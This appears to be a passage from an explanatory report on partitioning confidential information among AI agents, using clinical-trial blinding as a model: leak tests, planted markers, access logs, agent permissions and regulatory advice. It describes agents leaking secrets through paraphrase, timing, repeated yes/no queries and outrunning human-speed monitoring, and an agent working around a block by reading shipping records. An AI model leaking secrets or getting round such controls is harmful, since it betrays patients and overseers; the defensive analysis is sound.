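A tester can show that two probabilities probably differ by less than some limit, but only for the files she tried. She can't prove that they are exactly equal, however many runs she does.

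Suppose the drug company builds a test copy of its whole system, including the locked database that holds the treatment code. The tester runs the safety-review agent 100 times with one patient's code set to "drug" and 100 times with it set to "placebo". The agent blames the treatment for the patient's illness in 34 of the "drug" runs and 18 of the "placebo" runs, a difference of 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 28. The agent was never supposed to receive the code, so something in the system is leaking it to the agent, perhaps a search index or another agent's notes.

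The tester should compare everything the agent does, including its messages, notes and web searches, but should choose the main comparisons in advance, because if there are enough comparisons, some will show differences by chance. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran a test of this kind with 244 pairs of agent runs, in which the two runs in each pair differed in a single protected fact.

A tester can also use this method to trace a secret through several agents. The tester could change the interim result in the statistics agent's files and rerun all five agents. If the supply agent then orders fewer packs and the draft for shareholders becomes more cautious, the tester has found the leak.

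But this test has a large gap, because it doesn't detect an agent that infers treatments from side effects. If the tester changes a patient's code and leaves the side effects alone, the agent will make the same inference both times, its outputs will match, and it will pass. The tester can't easily fix this by rewriting the side effects as well, because the agent is supposed to use them. To find out whether an agent can infer the treatment, the tester needs the guess test, with real patients from both arms of the trial. An institution concerned about both disclosure and inference needs both tests.

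### Planted markers and access logs

An institution can also plant a marker, a false record that exists in only one restricted folder, such as an invented patient with a random twelve-digit reference number. If that number turns up in an email or in another agent's notes, it almost certainly came from that folder. If each folder has a different marker, the institution can tell which one leaked.

A marker planted in a file, such as an invented patient, reveals a leak only if the agent copies it. The marker is lost if the agent paraphrases the file or adds the invented patient to a total, and most leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests were paraphrases. Nor does the marker appear when an agent only changes its advice after reading the file. In a clinical trial, someone must also make sure that the invented patient never enters the analysis.

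Access logs record which agent opened which file and when. They are the best way to find access that nobody intended, and they cover every working day, while the other tests cover only the cases that somebody tried. But they don't show what an agent inferred from files it was allowed to open, or what it learned in training or from messages the institution doesn't log. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log may not show whether the agent or the employee opened the file.

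### Convincing people outside

All these checks need access to the institution's systems, which outsiders whose information is at stake usually don't have. A dispute between a Copenhagen biologist and Anthropic in September 2026 showed how hard it is to settle a question about separation without that access.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and noticed a repeating pattern beside a known type of enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen,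 said the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) gives more of what both sides told the newspaper. Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year, but had published nothing. The team used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

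Mestre has not accused Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he told CNN that he can't show that it did, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's description suggests.

Anthropic has offered some evidence beyond its denial. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* in which Claude reads the DNA directly and recognises the repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agents could see the pattern for themselves, but it doesn't rule out that training had made them more likely to look closely at this enzyme. Independent discovery is also quite plausible, since other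 specialists already knew of these systems. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us" did.

In principle, the changed-secret test would settle the question about training. Anthropic would retrain the model without the team's conversations, if they were ever included, and repeat the search. Only Anthropic could do this, and it would be enormously expensive. A cheaper test would use an older Claude model whose training ended before the team shared its findings. If that model also found the pattern, the conversations weren't necessary, but if it failed, it might just have been too weak.

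A marker, such as a random number in his drafts, might have helped Mestre. If Claude could complete the number from its first few digits, that would be strong evidence that it had been trained on the drafts. Failure would prove little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. An independent auditor with access to the training data could search for the drafts, and Anthropic's access logs could show whether its biologists had opened user conversations. Neither side has published such evidence. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre is giving up Claude anyway. If Anthropic's denial is true, the company has lost a user because it couldn't show him that the separation had held.

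Checking records afterwards is also expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents.

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a partition has failed without the institution's help. In Georgia, a Princeton researcher used public records and a $20 AI coding agent to recover the order in which 1.52 million secret ballots were cast, and the state's election board held an emergency meeting. But if he had failed, voters would have learned only that one person with one agent couldn't recover the order.

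## Which trial practices carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Trials adopted most of their secrecy rules because of particular failures, and an institution can apply most of these rules to an agent by setting its permissions. Some rules work better in software than they did with envelopes and telephones, but others depend on things an agent doesn't have, such as a career to lose.

### From trial rules to permissions

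The steering committee running ADAPT looked at the interim results and then stopped the trial. Trials try to keep anyone who produces or holds a secret from making decisions that the secret could bias. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the main international rules for drug trials, sponsor staff who deal with hospitals should not see unblinding information unless the trial's design justifies it. For agents, the separation has to cover tools as well as files. An agent that compares the trial arms should have no tool for ordering drugs, booking meetings or messaging other agents. No agent needs to handle the random sequence, because an ordinary program can generate and hold it.

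In a couple of the cases that Schulz heard about, a central randomisation office gave recruiters several future assignments at once. Software can instead release one assignment at a time, and only after it has received the patient's number, her consent and confirmation that she is eligible, and has written her enrolment to a record that nobody can delete. It also has to reject invented patients and cancelled enrolments, or an agent in an unblinded trial could keep requesting assignments until a particular one came up. A ministry that uses an agent to judge bids for a contract could follow the same order, withholding the prices until software has locked the agent's quality scores.

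Orexigen received the Light Study's early figures, whereas most sponsors receive only a recommendation. An institution can limit an agent to a recommendation by having it fill in a fixed form. Silverlock describes a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and submits its result in a set format with a size limit and no free text. Software stores the result and returns a reference number, and the agent's only tool for posting accepts only that number. Silverlock's format allows totals, which would reveal too much in a trial, where the totals for each arm must stay secret. A trial's form could offer only "continue", "change" and "stop", so each answer would reveal at most 1.6 bits of information.

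Calling the arms A and B doesn't hide which is which from anyone who knows that the drug causes nausea. Replacing names with codes before an agent reads a file has the same weakness, so the file should keep its original sensitivity label. The ICH guideline calls for a participant code that links all of a person's data, but such a code also makes it easier to join files. Anyone with both the supply records and a file of symptom scores can match participant 417's pack number to her score. A sponsor can keep the single code in its database and give each agent different substitute codes.

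In the invented blood-pressure trial, a new target of 550 patients revealed the interim effect to two decimal places. The remedy was to allow only a few possible sample sizes. An agent's running time can also leak information. If the statistics agent normally runs for ten minutes but takes two hours when the committee has questions, whoever pays the computing bill could infer that there were questions. To prevent this, software can deliver each report at a fixed hour, and the bill can show only a monthly total.

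Orexigen had a written plan that limited access to the early results, but more than 100 people still saw them. Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor's procedures should state who was unblinded, when and for what purpose, and who should remain blinded. Software can enforce such a list. For example, Silverlock's finance agent has no general messaging tool, and access-control software outside the model fixes the recipient before the agent starts work. These controls don't stop the recipient from passing the report on, as Gilman did.

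Emergency access is the hardest rule to get right. In the alteplase trial, staff opened eight emergency envelopes without recording a safety reason. The guideline requires investigators to be able to unblind a patient "without undue delay and hindrance", while protecting everyone else's assignment, and to document what they did. In software, a doctor could enter one patient's number and a reason, and see that patient's treatment at once. She shouldn't have to wait for a person or an agent to approve the request. Silverlock's design withholds protected data whenever part of the system fails to respond. Although that is sensible for ledgers, it is dangerous when a patient is in a coma, so the doctor also needs a way to get the information during a software failure, such as a staffed telephone line.

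### Permissions for the five agents

The invented drug company could apply these rules to its five agents as follows.

| Agent | Reads | Writes | Remembers between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Hospital records and entry criteria | A list of suitable patients, for hospital staff to approach | Which patients it has already put forward |
| Safety review | One patient's history and an account of the illness, without scores that measure benefit | A fixed form on whether the treatment may be to blame, for a safety physician | Nothing |
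| Drug supply | Contents of numbered packs, stock at each hospital and planned recruitment | Orders in standard sizes | Stock and past orders |
| Interim statistics | Assignments, outcomes and the approved analysis plan | A report for the DMC and its statistician | Nothing; the statistician supplies earlier reports when needed |
| Investor communications | Published facts and approved statements | Drafts for a person to check | Past announcements |

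Under the labels described earlier, the safety-review agent could read every patient's outcomes. Here it has less access: a fresh copy of the agent reads each file, and no copy sees any benefit scores. The agent may still guess from side effects that a patient is on the drug, but it can't turn its guesses into an interim result.

The supply agent orders enough packs for the largest trial the protocol allows, whatever the interim results are. The company may waste some packs, but anyone can read the purchase order without learning how the trial is going. As a further precaution, the investor-communications agent no longer reads purchasing records.

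### A safety alarm

A trial patient arrives at a hospital with jaundice and confusion. Her doctor needs to know what she has been taking, so he enters her number and a reason in the unblinding tool. The tool shows that she is on the drug and logs his name, the time and the reason. The company numbered its packs in random order, so he learns nothing about anyone else's treatment.

The safety-review agent receives the patient's file only up to the moment of unblinding. Later notes might reveal the treatment, for example by recording that the doctor stopped the tablets as soon as he found out what they were. But the cut-off removes useful evidence, because recovery after stopping a medicine is good evidence that the medicine caused the illness. The agent marks the illness as possibly related to the treatment, and a physician outside the trial team, who is allowed to see the treatment and the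 later notes, makes the final judgement. The same physician reports the case to regulators if they need to know the treatment.

Two more patients develop liver failure within the year. If a trial of this size normally averages half a case a year, the probability of three or more cases in a year by chance is about 1.4%. The safety-review agent can't detect this pattern because each of its copies has read only one file. The company therefore needs a counter that triggers a report to the DMC at the third case. The counter uses the total for both arms, which blinded staff already know, so they learn nothing new about the drug from the fact that a report was sent.

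The report shows the committee that all three patients were on the drug. If the drug were harmless, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three cases fell in the drug arm, so the committee has reason to worry but no proof of harm. The committee also needs to know how much the drug is helping patients.

Staff may be able to infer which arm the cases were in from what the committee does. If the committee recommends extra liver tests for everyone in the trial, staff will suspect that the cases were in the drug arm. The company can avoid this by writing into the protocol that a third case automatically triggers the tests, whichever arms the patients are in. However, patients then have to give blood even when all the cases were on placebo.

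### An interim look

Before the trial begins, the company and the committee agree on the analysis, its recipients and the date of the interim look. On that date, a new copy of the statistics agent receives the assignments, the outcomes and an approved analysis program. It runs the program, checks for errors and writes the report. Once the committee has the report, software deletes the agent's context. The committee meets in closed session, and its chair selects "continue" on the form.

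The supply agent keeps ordering for the largest permitted trial. The investor-communications agent learns the one-word decision when the company publishes it, and drafts a short announcement from that word alone.

People can still infer something about the interim results. An investor who knows the stopping boundaries can tell from "continue" that the drug's results have probably not crossed them. The statistics agent's activity log may contain parts of the result, so the company has to protect the log as carefully as the report. If a committee member asks for another analysis, the agent's extra run shows that the committee noticed something. The company could easily hide this by scheduling a second run after every interim look, even when nobody has a question.

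A recommendation to change the trial would be harder to contain, because a few named people at the sponsor would need to see some of the results to decide whether to accept it. If an agent helped them, the sponsor would have to erase the agent's context afterward and keep its notes out of every other task on the trial.

### Where agents differ from committee members

An institution can end an AI agent's session and erase its context, whereas Gilman could not forget the bapineuzumab results before his next call with an investor. When an assessor accidentally learns a patient's treatment, the trial has to find another assessor, but an institution can replace a safety-review agent with a fresh copy in seconds. It can also let an agent read a secret, release one approved number and erase the rest. But erasing the context doesn't remove stored notes, logs, sent messages or anything the vendor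 has kept.

Threats of penalties like Martoma's and Gilman's give committee members a reason to keep quiet, but they work less well on agents, which have no savings or liberty to lose. An agent has no shares to sell either, but its user may, and in Fu and colleagues' office tests agents disclosed secrets just because the user asked for a thorough answer. Responsibility therefore has to rest with the people who set an agent's permissions. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares this with the registers in which companies list who may authorise what, and says most companies that deploy AI have no such register for it.

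In a trial, a committee member and a sponsor's manager are different people, but two copies of one AI model may work on opposite sides of a partition. The copies don't share their contexts, so this alone leaks nothing, but information would cross the partition if the vendor trained a later version on records from both sides. One copy might also be unusually good at working out what the other had read, since it would have responded to the same facts in a similar way. This second risk is plausible but has not been demonstrated. An institution could test for it by showing one copy the other's messages and asking it to guess the confidential information.

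A more ordinary problem is that copies of a model can make the same mistakes. If a model fails to recognise a paraphrased secret when writing a message, another copy may miss it when checking the message. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. Checking with a different company's model would help, though two models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same things.

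An agent can also send thousands of queries an hour, far more than a curious executive could put to a committee chairman by telephone. If the statistics agent answers only yes or no, ten questions are enough to find a secret whole number between 1 and 1,024, because each answer can halve the range. Coarse answers therefore protect a secret only if software also limits the total number of answers given to all copies of the questioning agent. Silverlock adds that an agent can read a table and send it elsewhere before monitoring designed for human speed reacts.

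An agent may serve several people with different permissions at once. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't. If the agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, it may reveal that information when Bob later asks a question. Storing an answer for Alice and reusing it for Bob would also be a leak. Silverlock isn't comfortable saying that a complete solution can be built today. Monitoring committees avoid the problem by splitting their meetings into open and closed sessions. An institution can do much the same by limiting a shared agent to information that all its users may read and giving Alice a separate agent for the rest, though the shared agent will be less useful to her.

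Keeping information confidential is also easier in a trial than in most institutions, because the people planning the trial know in advance what to hide and when they can stop hiding it. A bank working on many deals has to keep deciding which facts are secret, from whom and for how long.

### The case against more partitions

The three liver cases show how partitions can hide a danger. Each copy of the safety-review agent did its job, but none could see that other patients had the same illness. The FDA advises against blinding a data monitoring committee for a similar reason. More partitions would create more of these gaps, and an agent that has never seen the other cases can't report that they are missing.

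Trials deal with this by giving the complete data to people who have no other job in the trial. That is a good solution, but someone still has to look for dangers that planners did not foresee. The company's counter detected liver failure because someone had listed it. It would have missed an unexpected pattern, such as falls in some patients and blurred vision in others. The DMC could find such a pattern only by reading widely across the cases in each arm.

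Restrictions also stop useful work, as the FIDES tests showed. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless actions, and proposes using the activity log to adjust them. The system suggests removing permissions that agents never use, and adding access when refusals keep coinciding with failed work and the task needs that access. A person approves each change, which applies only to future tasks.

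This should reduce the burden over time. But Silverlock warns that an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and that an unused permission may exist for rare cases. Emergency unblinding is an example. A trial might go a year without needing it, and a reviewer who looked only at usage would remove it.

An institution can also save the strictest controls for agents whose work affects important results. Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data*, a guest column by a compliance executive, applies this idea to a sponsor's suppliers. In its hypothetical trial, one supplier runs the system that measures the main outcome and another provides training materials. The sponsor samples the first supplier's records and reviews access changes, but treats the second as low risk. By the same reasoning, an agent that formats training slides doesn't need the restrictions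 placed on a safety reviewer if it can't reach the same files.

Silverlock argues that if people must approve everything that crosses a partition, and nearly all of it is harmless, they start approving requests without reading them. He would reserve human approval for changes to an agent's standing permissions and for a few high-risk actions.

Supervision creates a more basic conflict, because a supervisor may need to see both sides of a partition to notice a leak. The records she uses can become the easiest place to find every secret. Nadella wants each meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof, human-readable evidence that is detailed enough to reproduce how the model reached an outcome. Silverlock would record who read or changed what, without routinely storing entire prompts and responses. His records are safer to share, but a supervisor using them might miss a hint about the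 interim result in a friendly message. An institution could keep access records for ordinary supervisors and the full text for an auditor who has no other role in the work.

Partitions can also suit an institution that would rather not know something. A bank could separate the agent that reads customers' complaints from the agent that reviews fees, and later say that nobody had connected the complaints to the fees. In the Maryland lead trial, the appeals court treated the researchers' ignorance as a point in their favour. This risk is a good reason to pair a partition with someone who has the access and the duty to look for harm, as a DMC does.

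### What regulators and companies now advise

The ICH rules on blinding and user accounts have been in force in the EU since July 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's text, permissions should reflect a user's duties and organisation, and the blinding arrangements. Sponsors and hospitals should withdraw permissions users no longer need, review the others periodically and record each change. They should also document every unblinding, including accidental ones, and assess how any unplanned unblinding affected the trial's results.

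These rules don't mention AI agents, but most of them apply to agents easily. Two are harder to apply. Access should be attributable to an individual, which is impossible if an agent and an employee share an account. Sponsors should also check a system again after significant changes. A vendor can update the model behind an agent, and a partition test on the old model may be a poor guide to how well the new one makes inferences.

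In June 2026, ICH's members added an annex to the E6(R3) guideline on trials that use home visits, routine care or ordinary medical records. Canada has applied the annex since November and the EU will do so from 15 January 2027, but the American and British regulators had not announced dates by early December, according to a column in Clinical Leader. The columnist expects inspectors to start testing whether companies' data controls follow the guideline in practice. *Interpreting ICH E6(R3)*, from ACRO, a trade association for companies that run trials, includes a tool on who may be unblinded and what to do when unblinding happens. A sponsor could extend that tool to AI agents.

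The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications covers whether a model's output is credible enough for a particular use, rather than what an agent should be allowed to know. It excludes tools that only make internal work more efficient and don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. An agent that drafts routine documents, which might seem to be excluded, would put the trial's reliability at risk if it learned the interim result and passed it on.

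Work on identifying agents is at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been running a series of blog posts on agents' identities and permissions, beginning with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), an October post in the series, sets out non-binding principles for designers. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software uses after logging in. These guidelines can help stop an attacker from stealing an agent's pass, but they don't determine what the agent itself should know.

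Microsoft AI has drafted a 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

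The rule about failing a task would be valuable in a partitioned institution. Suppose software blocks the supply agent from seeing how the trial is going. An agent determined to finish its order might look for clues in shipping records, while one that followed the code would report that it couldn't complete the task. But the agent has to recognise that this is a workaround, and if it already has permission to read shipping records, it may see nothing wrong with using them.

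Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in Nadella's essay for companies that use models. Nadella would treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without bad intentions. He therefore argues that the controls on what a model can read and do should sit outside the model. He also argues that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, and that companies should promptly tell the people affected when something goes wrong. According to Neely, Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November 2026 that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

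This is sound security advice, and it fits most of the lessons about disclosure from clinical trials. The emergency brake is less useful for secrets than for other harms, because stopping an agent can't take back a message that someone has already read. The essay also doesn't mention that knowledge can bias judgement, which is the main reason for hiding information from honest people in trials. A company could follow all seven rules and still let its safety-review agent read the treatment code, provided the company approved and logged the access.
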